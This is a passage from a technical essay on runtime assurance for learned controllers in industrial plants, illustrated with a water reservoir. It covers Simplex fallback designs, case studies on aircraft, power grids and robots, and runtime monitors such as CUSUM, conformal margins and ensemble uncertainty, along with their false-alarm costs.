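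Switching is harder in a plant with several learned controllers, because any of them may be running on its baseline at a given moment. With $n$ pairs of controllers there are $2^n$ combinations, each with its own recoverable region, so ten pumping stations with one pair each would have 1,024. Phan and colleagues avoid this by giving each component a contract that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others, so engineers can work out the switching rule for one component at a time.

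Their example is a small rover that must never run out of power. When the battery is low, the planning component switches to its baseline, which sends the rover back to the last power station. This works only if the way back takes no more energy than the way out. The navigation component's baseline guarantees this, but its advanced controller doesn't, so both components have to switch together. A waterworks would have the same problem if the fallback at an upper reservoir drew 400 m³/h from a lower one. The controller at the lower reservoir would also have to switch, unless it could guarantee that supply.

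### What has to be verified

Classical Simplex requires a baseline controller that engineers have verified in advance, which can be hard to obtain. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) states that there is no direct method for constructing a trusted baseline and decision module when the plant or its limits are nonlinear. Many controllers that work well in practice, including neural networks, are also difficult to verify.

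Their alternative, Black-Box Simplex, allows an unverified baseline. The baseline proposes a whole sequence of commands, and the decision module checks that particular sequence before relying on it. Each step runs as follows:

1. The learned controller proposes a command for the current step.
2. The baseline adds further commands, making a plan that starts with the learned controller's command and then brings the plant to safety.
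3. The decision module predicts the effects of the plan. If the plan keeps the plant safe for good, it replaces the plan in storage. Otherwise the old plan stays.
4. The decision module sends the first command of the stored plan to the equipment and deletes it from the plan. If only one command is left, it keeps that command and repeats it.
5. The plant responds, and the next step begins.

Suppose the reservoir is at 1.18 m at peak demand with the pump running, and there is no sensor error. The model proposes stopping the pump, and the baseline completes the plan with a restart five minutes later. The decision module predicts that the level will fall to 1.13 m, then to 1.03 m while the pump starts, and then rise, so it accepts the plan and the pump stops. Five minutes later the model proposes leaving the pump off. A new plan with that command would take the level down to 0.98 m, so the decision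 module rejects it and issues the next command in the stored plan, which is the restart. The level never falls below 1.03 m.

The safety proof starts with a safe plan in storage. After the plan's first command runs, the rest of the plan is still safe, and only another safe plan can replace it. A safe plan is therefore in storage at every step, even if both controllers are wrong, freeze or return nonsense. The predictive safety filter described earlier also keeps its last good plan, but here the plans can come from any controller.

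This proof would also hold for a decision module that rejected every plan, in which case the model would never control anything. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem. The model keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a safe plan available, the baseline finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan.

The method needs an accurate model of the plant, a bound on the disturbances, and a last command that is safe to repeat indefinitely. A parked car or a landed drone has such a command, but the reservoir does not. A constant 400 m³/h overflows it at night, 50 m³/h empties it by day, and at any constant rate in between the level drifts towards one limit or the other unless the rate happens to match the average demand. The plan would have to end with a rule that responds to the level, and somebody would have to verify that rule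 in advance. Mehmood and colleagues mention a similar solution, in which the plan brings the plant into a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it stable. Many plants in continuous operation therefore probably still need a small verified controller to back up the unverified baseline.

### Robots and aircraft in simulation

The two case studies ran entirely in simulation. In the first, robots start on a circle of radius 10 and cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. With seven robots, the baseline produced an unsafe plan at step 11, and the stored plan brought all seven to safety. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected ten plans. All the robots reached their targets, and the smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units.

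The second study used a detailed flight model of the F-16 fighter. An autopilot sent each aircraft straight across a circle, towards a collision in the middle. The baseline was a set of neural networks, designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft, that advise pilots to turn left or right. The original arrangement followed this advice directly, while Black-Box Simplex checked that plans kept the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

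| Aircraft | Smallest separation, original (ft) | Smallest separation, Black-Box Simplex (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 |

In the row with four aircraft, both arrangements were safe, but the aircraft made much larger detours under the original one. A decision module that can check a particular plan doesn't have to intervene as early as one that relies on general advice.

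With fifteen aircraft the margin was half a foot, which is enough only if the decision module's model matches the aircraft almost perfectly. Computing time could also be a problem, because the laptop simulated one aircraft only 55 times faster than real time. If it had to simulate fifteen in turn during the two seconds between decisions, it could simulate only about seven seconds ahead. When a check takes too long, the decision module abandons it and uses the stored plan, which keeps the aircraft safe but overrides the learned controller more often.

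The classical approach is better for the reservoir because engineers can verify the switching level on paper and the decision module only has to compare two numbers. Checking plans during operation makes sense when engineers can't compute a plant's recoverable region in advance, but it still requires a trustworthy plant model and makes the decision module more complicated.

### A power-grid controller with two checks

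*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) applies a fallback to a simulated power grid with 48 generators. A learned controller adjusts the generators' output every tenth of a second to hold the grid's frequency and the power flows between its areas. Grid operators normally use automatic generation control for this, which in the simulation was a tuned PID controller. The learned controller is a Decision Transformer, a neural network of the type used in language models, trained on twelve hours of simulated PID operation.

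Each proposal goes through two checks. The first limits how fast generators may change their output and estimates whether any line would be overloaded. The second treats the whole grid as a single rotating machine and predicts its frequency for one second. It rejects the proposal if the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz, where utilities start to disconnect customers, or change faster than 0.5 Hz per second. If the proposal fails either check, the system sends the PID controller's command instead.

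How often this happened depended on the grid's inertia, the rotating mass in its generators that slows changes in frequency. Shamseldein had trained the learned controller on a version of the grid in which 30% of the generators had lost most of their inertia.

| Share of generators with reduced inertia | Steps with fallback |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% |
| 15% | 99.9% |
| 30% (as in training) | 1.6% |
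| 50% | 11.5% |

On the original grid, the PID controller was therefore in charge almost all the time. Shamseldein presents this as successful protection, and unfamiliar conditions did trigger the switch to the conventional controller. But an operator who installed the learned controller would rarely have used it. The fallback rate also varied between training runs. A retrained version fell back in 14% of steps, and one trained on a tenth of the data never did.

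The results provide little evidence on whether the PID controller can rescue the grid, because the simulator balances generation and demand at every step, which keeps the frequency near 60 Hz whichever controller is running. This also kept the PID controller's accumulated control error close to zero, so the headline result, a cut of over 99% in that error, is a small reduction in absolute terms. Shamseldein acknowledges that the percentage could mislead on its own. Tests of line outages added little, because the simulator found a solution for only one of twenty.

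The design's two checks examine only the learned controller's command. They don't establish that the PID controller could recover from the state an approved command leads to, and nothing checks the PID controller's own command. Classical Simplex would require both. Shamseldein's claim that the fallback limits the worst case to current industry standards therefore holds only if the learned controller hasn't already put the grid in a state that conventional control can't handle.

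The checks would miss some of these states. A model with a single machine can't represent two regions swinging against each other, and Shamseldein lists these oscillations and voltage collapse among the things the checks miss. In a simplified stability analysis, the PID controller more than doubled the damping of the main oscillation between regions, while the learned controller added none. Shamseldein thinks this analysis can't fully capture the learned controller's behaviour, so its effect on these oscillations remains uncertain in the states where an operator would most need to know it.

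### More than one fallback

A recoverable region that covers all conditions has to allow for the worst of them. Jäger and colleagues compute separate regions for different conditions in advance, and during operation the decision module uses only those that currently apply. At the reservoir, the condition could be the time of day. If night-time demand never exceeds 100 m³/h, the water level falls by at most 0.2 m an hour and the switching level drops from 1.20 to 1.10 m. But the lower switching level is safe only if demand stays low until the fallback has finished its recovery, so the decision module should already be using the daytime level by half past five in the morning.

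The design also has several fallback controllers. The learned controller may continue as long as at least one of them could recover the plant, and the decision module may switch to a faster one during a recovery. If the waterworks could also open a valve from a neighbouring reservoir within one minute, this fallback would need only six minutes of reserve instead of fifteen, and the switching level would be 1.11 m even at peak demand.

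The test used a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path and had two fallback controllers, one cautious and one faster. In an idealised simulation, the decision module predicted one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead, and the robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs despite a steering fault in each. With both fallbacks available, the system switched at an average of 44 cm from the path, compared with 41 cm and 39 cm when only one or the other was available. The learned or faulty controller could therefore stray 3 to 5 cm further, on average, before a fallback took over.

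On the real robot, the same look-ahead failed badly. The largest deviations from the path, again with deliberate steering faults, were:

| Look-ahead | One fallback | Two fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 10.82 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The mathematical model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays, so the robot had often left its true recoverable region before the decision module reacted. A more detailed simulation had revealed the problem before the road tests. Jäger and colleagues solved it by making the module look further ahead, but they chose the distance by trial and error, so the proof no longer covers the result.

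The results in the row for a half-second look-ahead suggest that a second fallback may not make a plant safer. Each fallback alone kept the robot within the limit in all 86 interventions, but the pair together exceeded it in 3 of 43. The violations occurred when the decision module switched directly to the faster controller. The pair then guarded a neural network that had learned to steer from a human driver, this time with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The robot stayed within 42 cm of its path in three runs and needed about one short intervention per run.

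### Aircraft that pull up by themselves

A fallback of this type has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, guards against a human pilot's errors instead of a neural network's. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS then took control and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

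The system has one recovery manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. It continually predicts the manoeuvre's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path touches the terrain plus a safety buffer, the system carries out the manoeuvre. In Simplex terms, the aircraft is then about to leave the region from which its one fixed, verified baseline can recover it. Engineers accepted that this manoeuvre would not always be the best escape so that they had only one to verify. Pilots also already knew it from their training.

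Switching too early would have made the system useless. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and one told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

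A waterworks has no reason to wait so long before switching. If the decision module takes over the reservoir an hour early, the town pays slightly more for electricity. Auto GCAS is good evidence that a fallback can act very late and still work, given a well-understood vehicle and years of testing, but it is weaker evidence for plants whose behaviour engineers know less precisely.

Aviation also has a standard for such designs, ASTM F3269. It covers runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft, meaning software that monitors an unverified controller during operation and intervenes when necessary. The first edition builds on Simplex and, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, relies on verifying the baseline, the monitor and the switching logic. This places it on the classical side of the dispute. By 2022, a second edition allowed for safety filters.

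The standard allows several recovery functions side by side, and these can conflict. One function may keep an aircraft away from the ground while another keeps it out of forbidden airspace, and both may need to act at the same time. Separate functions are easier to verify, but the decision module then has to rank them, and the aircraft may avoid the ground by entering the forbidden airspace. A combined function can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it is much more expensive and time-consuming. The reservoir has the same problem on a smaller scale if one fallback starts the pump because the water is low while another stops it because the motor is overheating.

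### Language models under the same arrangement

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the bottom layer of a research agenda for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that process text and images. The foundation model would help interpret sensor data, draft specifications and suggest plans, but it would not control equipment directly. Other software would check its output wherever engineers can state formally what is correct. During operation, a monitor would watch the learning-based controller, and a verified controller would take over when the monitor detected unsafe behaviour.

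Zheng and colleagues set out a programme for future work and report no measurements. A decision module can only be as reliable as its information about the plant, and they warn against treating a neural network's interpretation of sensor data as fact. They want the interface to report explicitly when something is unknown or uncertain. If a language model reads the reservoir's level from a camera image and passes the figure to the decision module, an error in reading the image can also prevent the switch to the fallback controller, so the decision module should have its own level sensor.

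### What the fallback costs

At the reservoir, switching at 1.20 m prevents the model from using the lowest 20 cm of permitted water. That is 100 m³, or about 3% of a day's consumption, less than the 250 m³ that the barrier filter with $\gamma = 0.1$ held back at peak demand. More complex plants are likely to lose more of their permitted operating range, because the methods for computing their recoverable regions leave out many states from which the baseline could recover.

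The switch also comes earlier than necessary on most days, because the switching level is set for the highest demand and the largest sensor error. At an average demand of 150 m³/h and with an accurate sensor, a switch at 1.20 m leaves the level at 1.15 m when the pump starts to deliver. The model could safely have stayed in control for another half hour, but the decision module cannot rule out that demand will double in the next few minutes.

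Upkeep may be the largest burden. The waterworks has to maintain a second controller that it may never need, along with its sensors, its pump and the figures used to set the switching level. Suppose wear increases the pump's starting time from ten to twenty minutes and nobody notices, because the model rarely stops the pump when the water is low. Switching at 1.20 m can then let the level fall to 0.90 m, so the correct switching level would be 1.30 m. Engineers have to measure the starting time regularly, while the model is not controlling the pump and the reservoir is full enough for a failed test to do no harm.

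They also have to revise the figures as the town grows. At a peak demand of 350 m³/h, the switching level rises only to about 1.23 m, but the baseline refills the reservoir at half its former rate. Above 400 m³/h, the pump can't keep up with demand, and whether any switching level is safe depends on how long the peak lasts.

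## Signals that trigger a fallback

The reservoir's switching level of 1.20 m protects the town from any command the model could issue, as long as the figures used to calculate it are right. But this trigger fails if the level sensor is stuck, and for many plants engineers can't compute such a threshold. Operators can therefore add runtime monitors, programs that check the plant, the data and the model for other signs of trouble. Signs less directly related to the plant's limits can appear earlier, but they cause more false alarms.

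### A limit about to be broken

The most direct signal is a prediction that the next command would take the plant past a limit. Shamseldein's grid controller predicts the power flow on every line as

$$P_{\text{pred}} = P_{\text{meas}} + H\,(a_t - a_{t-1})$$

where $P_{\text{meas}}$ is the measured flow, $a_t - a_{t-1}$ is the change in the command, and the matrix $H$ contains the effect of that change on each line. The calculation is so quick that Shamseldein's system can send the PID controller's command in the same step.

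Predictions are never exact, so the trigger needs a margin for error. Conformal prediction takes this margin from past errors. Engineers sort $n$ past errors by size and use the one in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 199 past errors and $\alpha = 5\%$, the margin is the 190th smallest error. If this is 4 cm for predictions of the reservoir's level 15 minutes ahead, and the minimum level is 1 m, the fallback starts when the predicted level is below 1.04 m. The probability that the next error exceeds the margin is at most 5%, provided that this error is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

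*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes an override that starts when the worst case within a conformal margin would break a safety rule. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), a conformal monitor missed fewer dangerous situations than its guarantee allowed. Predicting the quantity subject to a safety limit also gave better warning than measuring its current value.

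This signal misses whatever the prediction leaves out. If a main bursts just after a reading and the outflow rises to 900 m³/h, the level can fall by 15 cm before the next reading.

### A missed deadline or heartbeat

A watchdog timer restarts whenever an answer arrives from the model, and triggers the fallback if it runs out. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), which deals with mobile networks, gives the condition that the timing has to meet:

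$$T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{assurance}} + T_{\text{enforcement}} \le T_{\text{control}}$$

The system must make, check and carry out each decision within one control period, which is easy in slow plants. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for a hotel's chilled-water valves, so far run only in shadow mode, that responds within 188 milliseconds in a five-minute cycle. Its first version took 112 seconds to start, so every restart would have tripped a one-minute watchdog and triggered a needless fallback, though a fallback of that kind does little harm.

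A deadline alone can be slow to reveal a crash. If the reservoir model's machine fails just after its answer at 07:00, the next answer isn't overdue until 07:06. A heartbeat, a short message sent every ten seconds, would reveal the failure after three missed beats, at about 07:00:30. With the pump off at peak demand, the water level would drop 5.5 cm in the five and a half minutes between those times.

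A model can keep sending heartbeats while its answers are worthless. Ali and colleagues warn that a continually learning model that restarts with fresh random weights "serves noise while appearing healthy", so their software does not start if the saved weights don't fit the network. The watchdog should also check the time stamp of the sensor data behind each answer, because a model can respond on time using hour-old readings.

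### Implausible sensor data

The simplest checks look for readings that are missing, outside the physical range or suspiciously constant. The hotel software replaces a missing reading with an estimate from recent days at the same time of day. This keeps the forecasts going, but a controller could run for hours on estimates without anyone noticing. The decision module should therefore count consecutive estimates and trigger the fallback after a few.

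A residual test compares each reading $y_k$ with a prediction $\hat y_k$ from the plant's physics. At the reservoir, the prediction is the previous reading plus the change that the flows imply:

$$r_k = y_k - \hat y_k, \qquad \hat y_k = y_{k-1} + \frac{q_p - q_d}{6000}, \qquad \text{alarm if } |r_k| > \gamma$$

If the residual $r_k$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a threshold $\gamma$ of 3.3 cm gives a false alarm in 0.1% of readings. Suppose the sensor sticks at 3.00 m while the pump is off. At peak demand the level should fall by 5 cm in five minutes, so the test raises an alarm at the next reading. At 3 a.m., with a demand of 60 m³/h, it should fall by only 1 cm, so the test never raises an alarm.

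A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector adds up such small deviations. For readings that are too high, it computes

$$S_k = \max(0,\ S_{k-1} + r_k - \delta), \qquad \text{alarm if } S_k > \gamma$$

starting from zero. The allowance $\delta$ keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses a version with absolute residuals, and sets the sum back to zero after each alarm. With $\delta = 0.5$ cm, the night-time residual of 1 cm adds half a centimetre at each step. The choice of threshold trades speed against false alarms (approximate figures for independent, normally distributed residuals):

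| Threshold γ (cm) | Stuck sensor found after | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 min | 3 days |
| 8 | 1 h 25 min | 2 months |
| 10 | 1 h 45 min | 16 months |

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows how to find the threshold that produces a chosen false-alarm rate. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) describes CUSUM as more sensitive than single-reading tests to the subtle, persistent deviations that a careful attacker causes.

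CUSUM still misses deviations smaller than its allowance. A level sensor that drifts upwards by 0.3 cm per reading stays below $\delta$, but within an hour and a half its error exceeds the 5 cm that the switching level allows for. An attacker who knows $\delta$ and $\gamma$ can produce such a drift. A second level sensor of a different type would reveal it.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Readings can be correct but unlike anything in the model's training data. An out-of-distribution detector measures how far the current inputs are from that data. One common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, expresses this in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between inputs. For example, a demand of 250 m³/h is normal at eight in the morning, but if night-time demand averages 60 m³/h with a standard deviation of 10 m³/h, the same demand at three in the morning is 19 standard deviations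 above the mean. The detector can respond before the model sends its command.

Other detectors predict what the sensors should show next. The monitor for walking robots in *RAPT*, by Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026), compares its predictions with the readings 50 times a second. It caught 89% of anomalies in 78 trials on hardware. More elaborate signals don't always help. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how likely each change of state was forwards and in reverse, but the forward likelihood alone worked at least as well.

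An unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous. On a public holiday, a town may draw water at unusual hours. A well-designed model handles this without trouble, so a fallback triggered by the detector would bring no benefit.

### High model uncertainty

Ensembles address this more directly, by testing whether several models would do the same thing. If $M$ separately trained networks propose commands $f_1(x), \dots, f_M(x)$ with average $\bar f(x)$, the ensemble variance is

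$$u(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(f_m(x) - \bar f(x)\bigr)^2$$

Suppose five networks propose pump rates of 210, 215, 220, 225 and 230 m³/h. The standard deviation is 7 m³/h, and the average is probably a reasonable command. If they propose 0, 20, 200, 380 and 400 m³/h, the standard deviation is 170 m³/h. The training data evidently didn't determine the right rate, even though the average of 200 m³/h looks just as reasonable. This disagreement can trigger the fallback at once, but detecting it requires running five networks instead of one.

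When a system can fail within a second, even an immediate signal may leave little time to respond. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) describes a monitor that switches a robot to a balancing controller when it predicts a fall or is too uncertain. Under the strongest pushes, the monitor's most confident predictions came an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground.

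### A distribution network that switches on uncertainty

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, September 2026) uses uncertainty to switch controllers in simulated distribution networks, the local grids that deliver power to customers. The learned controller sets generators, batteries, capacitors and transformers once an hour. The larger test network has 907 connection points, and each command consists of 286 numbers.

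Several additional neural networks, called critics, judge the proposed command. Each critic predicts a probability distribution for the future return, which combines operating costs with penalties for broken limits. It does so several times with some of its neurons randomly switched off, so $M$ critics and $K$ runs give $B = MK$ distributions. Let $Q_b(\tau)$ be the value below which the return stays with probability $\tau$ according to distribution $b$, and $\bar Q(\tau)$ the average of these values over all $B$ distributions. Zhang measures the disagreement as

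$$\mathrm{EU} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\int_0^1 \bigl(Q_b(\tau) - \bar Q(\tau)\bigr)^2\,d\tau$$

The variance of the distributions' means is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and should rise in unfamiliar conditions. The average variance within the distributions is the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance variations in sunshine, prices or demand and which more data wouldn't reduce. Suppose two distributions have means of −16 and −20 and both have a standard deviation of 3. Each mean is 2 away from their average, so the epistemic uncertainty is 2² = 4 and the aleatoric uncertainty is 3² = 9. Only the epistemic uncertainty triggers the fallback, which is sensible because a cloudy but familiar day is no reason to replace the controller.

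To set the threshold, Zhang compares the learned controller with an optimal reference on data held back from training. The states in which the learned controller does much worse, in return or in broken limits, are the critical calibration states. The threshold is the $\epsilon$-quantile of their uncertainty scores:

$$\tau_{\text{fb}} = \hat Q_{\epsilon}\{\mathrm{EU}(s) : s \text{ critical}\}$$

With 200 critical states and $\epsilon = 10\%$, the threshold is roughly the twentieth-lowest score, and the fallback covers about 180 of the states. Each newly trained set of critics needs its own threshold, because scores from different sets are on different scales.

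At or above the threshold, an optimisation program takes over. It computes the cheapest command for the current hour that keeps a simplified physical model of the network within its limits. It doesn't depend on training data, so it still works when demand is unfamiliar. But it plans only one hour ahead, so it can't decide when to charge batteries for the evening, which is one reason to use a learned controller.

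Zhang's tests covered unfamiliar conditions, including noisy sensors, falsified measurements, demand surges, solar failures and real household data from London. The table compares the critics' disagreement with four conventional measures of distance from the training data. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar episode scores higher than a random ordinary one. The last two columns show how well each score's ranking of episodes matches the damage done (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no match).

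| Score | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% | Match with lost return | Match with broken limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics' disagreement | 0.986 | 5.8% | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | 5.9% | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | 6.0% | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | 6.4% | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | 8.4% | −0.16 | 0.08 |

The critics were hardly better than the older methods at detecting unfamiliar conditions. The detection figures are for eleven critics, and with five the false-alarm rate rose to 7.8%. The critics were much better at indicating which unfamiliar episodes would go badly, which is more useful for a fallback. Even so, each episode lasts a day, so a false-alarm rate of 5.8% in ordinary episodes would mean false alarms on about 21 days a year.

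In the fallback test with $\epsilon = 10\%$, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the held-out episodes, which removed 94.0% of the excess cost of broken limits in critical states and 90.7% of the lost return. With $\epsilon = 20\%$, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess cost. Handing over a random 61.5% would have removed at most about 61.5%, so the score selects the right episodes. But the learned controller kept control in only a quarter to two fifths of all held-out episodes. This share would presumably be larger in normal service, because the test concentrated on difficult conditions.

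An operator whose optimiser finishes well within the hour might reasonably consider running it all the time. The results also come entirely from simulation. If an attacker falsifies measurements, the optimiser would calculate from the same false data as the model.

### Why calibration fails when conditions change

The quantile fixes the share of calibration states that the threshold misses, but does not guarantee the same share for future states. Zhang took the critical states from synthetic demand surges, solar failures and price spikes. If future critical states come from ageing cables instead, the critics may agree more, and the threshold could miss far more than 10% of those states.

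Conformal thresholds have the same weakness, because a change in conditions breaks the exchangeability they rely on. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states this limitation for its own monitor, which recalculates its threshold for every moment of a robot's task. Suppose the 4 cm margin at the reservoir covered 95% of normally distributed prediction errors, and a new housing estate then doubles their size. The same margin now covers only 67% of errors, so the guarantee fails in the conditions for which the waterworks installed the monitor.

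Adjusting the threshold can change the operating conditions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that new safety margins lead to different control decisions, which change the distribution of future errors. If the waterworks raises the switching level, the plant operates at different levels, and the old error statistics may no longer apply.

The available remedies all need information that engineers may not have. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives more weight to calibration data that resemble the new conditions, which works if engineers know or can accurately estimate how much more common those conditions have become. Widening the margin protects against changes up to a limit that someone has to specify beforehand.

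A monitor can also keep learning in service. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), such a monitor performed as well as a frozen one just after an unannounced change in a robot's tasks, then outperformed it over the next 30 runs as it learned from the outcomes. Another version adapted only after a statistical test detected the change, but for three of the four robot models the test never detected it. At a reservoir with one dangerous situation a year, a monitor would have few failures to learn from.

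### Persistent disagreement with the baseline

The least direct signal is disagreement between the model's commands and those the baseline would have issued. A waterworks buys the model to act differently, so most disagreement is harmless or even welcome. The decision module should count only dangerous disagreements. At the reservoir, these could be decisions where the level is below 2.0 m and the model leaves the pump off when the rule would run it. If twelve in a row trigger the fallback, the level at peak demand can fall to about 1.45 m before the switch, and to 1.35 m before water arrives.

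Direction also matters in the hotel. Ali and colleagues measure how far each night's retrained controller departs from the existing one and how many of the larger departures make physical sense, such as opening a valve further in a room that is too warm. In one replay of recorded data, an early version drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the existing valve positions, which even a simple comparison would have caught.

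They also return a controller to shadow mode when its measured violation rate reaches 60%. In a simulated comparison for one unit, the historical control had comfort violations 57% of the time, so this threshold is less lax than it sounds. Engineers need to know the baseline's violation rate to judge such a threshold.

This signal responds slowly and misses errors that both controllers make. For example, if both read a stuck level sensor, they can agree while the reservoir empties.

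### One real alarm in a hundred

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per decision seems low. But the reservoir controller makes 105,120 decisions a year, so it produces about 105 needless fallbacks. If there is one real hazard a year and the monitor always catches it, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 105} \approx 0.9\%$$

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.001% per decision. CISA and its partners want operators to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives, and warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. People who have seen a hundred false alarms are unlikely to take the next alarm seriously. At a rate of 0.1% per decision, and with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 25%. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026)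 limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of operation instead of at each check.

How many false alarms are affordable depends on what each one costs. *RESCUE*, by Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), derives a break-even rate for robots that stop and start again after an alarm. In simplified form, it is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{L}{c}$$

where $p$ is the share of cases with a real failure, $L$ the average saving from acting on it, and $c$ the cost of a needless intervention. Suppose one in twenty hazards would otherwise empty the reservoir, at a cost of €200,000, so that $L$ is €10,000. A six-hour fallback forfeits about €2 of the model's savings, and the waterworks could afford false alarms in more than 4% of decisions. If each alarm also calls out an engineer for €100, the limit drops to 0.09%, and 105 false alarms a year are slightly too many. Automatic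 fallbacks can therefore be generous, while alarms that summon people can't.

In the robot simulations, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. Of 75 assessments using conventional measures of accuracy and timing, 61 were favourable to the real monitors. But in all 15 comparisons by cost, never intervening was at least as good as acting on their alarms.

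Even a correct alarm can be useless if the system can't recover. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted 66 failed robot runs from saved moments and tried to rescue them. Only 34 runs contained a moment from which the robot had a reasonable chance of success, whether it continued or used a scripted recovery. In some other conditions, the scripted recovery made matters worse.

### Three alarms in a row

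A common way to suppress false alarms is to require several in succession. With independent errors, the chance of three false alarms in a row is $0.001^3$, or about one needless fallback in 10,000 years. The price is a delay of ten minutes, since the decision module has to wait for two more checks. At peak demand the level falls by another 10 cm in that time, so the switching level for the reservoir rises from 1.20 to 1.30 m:

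$$h_{\text{switch}} = 1.00 + 0.6\cdot\frac{5 + 10 + 10}{60} + 0.05 = 1.30\ \text{m}$$

The model loses the use of another 50 m³ of water. Errors in neighbouring decisions are rarely independent; if they were, this would be a small loss for the benefit. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows that dependent errors in forecasts can make the monitor scores based on them dependent too.

If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing at the next decision, the 105 false alarms come in about ten runs averaging ten alarms each, and 81% of these runs last at least three decisions. Requiring three alarms in a row therefore still leaves eight or nine needless fallbacks a year. Different kinds of monitors are not independent either. If the flow meter fails, the residual test, the out-of-distribution detector and the ensemble may all respond, and the three alarms are then evidence of only one fault.

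### Confident errors

Signals based on the model's uncertainty miss some errors, because networks trained on the same data can share a mistake. BCOOLER's networks, for example, did not account for the effect of their own commands. If the training data for the reservoir recorded the pump's capacity as 450 m³/h instead of 400, every network in the ensemble will start refilling slightly too late. Because the inputs are ordinary and the networks agree, the variance stays close to zero and doesn't trigger a fallback.

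Such an error becomes visible only in the plant, when the level falls lower than it should. The trigger at 1.20 m then responds whether or not the model was confident. This is the best reason to keep a trigger based on measured limits even when signals that use more information are available. A stuck level sensor would also stop this trigger from responding, so the residual test has to run alongside it.

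### Fixed thresholds and learned monitors

Engineers can test the level trigger in a few minutes by feeding the decision module readings of 1.21 and 1.19 m, but they need statistics to test a learned monitor. By the rule of three, they need 300,000 decisions without a false alarm, or nearly three years of operation, to show that the monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 decisions. To show that it misses fewer than 10% of hazards, they need about 30 hazards without a miss, which takes 30 years at one hazard a year. Testing with simulated hazards is quicker but leaves the same gaps as in tests of the model itself. If the monitor keeps learning, the test results apply only to an earlier version.

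Learned monitors cover more conditions than fixed thresholds. A fixed threshold responds only to conditions specified in advance, while a learned monitor can detect an odd combination of ordinary values. But learned monitors' coverage is uneven, and *Streaming Failure Forecasting* found no monitor that was best on every set of tasks.

*Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) offers a compromise by learning a monitor as a finite automaton, a small table of states and transitions. Software can then check the automaton for missed and false alarms up to a chosen number of steps. The check is only as good as the probabilistic model of the plant it relies on, and building one for a regional grid would be hard.

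CISA and its partners suggest that, as an operator's processes mature, safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection. Adding anomaly detection while keeping the setpoints would be safer. A learned monitor doesn't need the power to remove the model; its alarm could instead raise the switching level from 1.20 to 2.0 m until the alarm clears. A false alarm then changes nothing as long as the reservoir stays above 2.0 m, and after a real alarm the fallback can start up to 80 minutes earlier at peak demand.

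## Handing over control and giving it back

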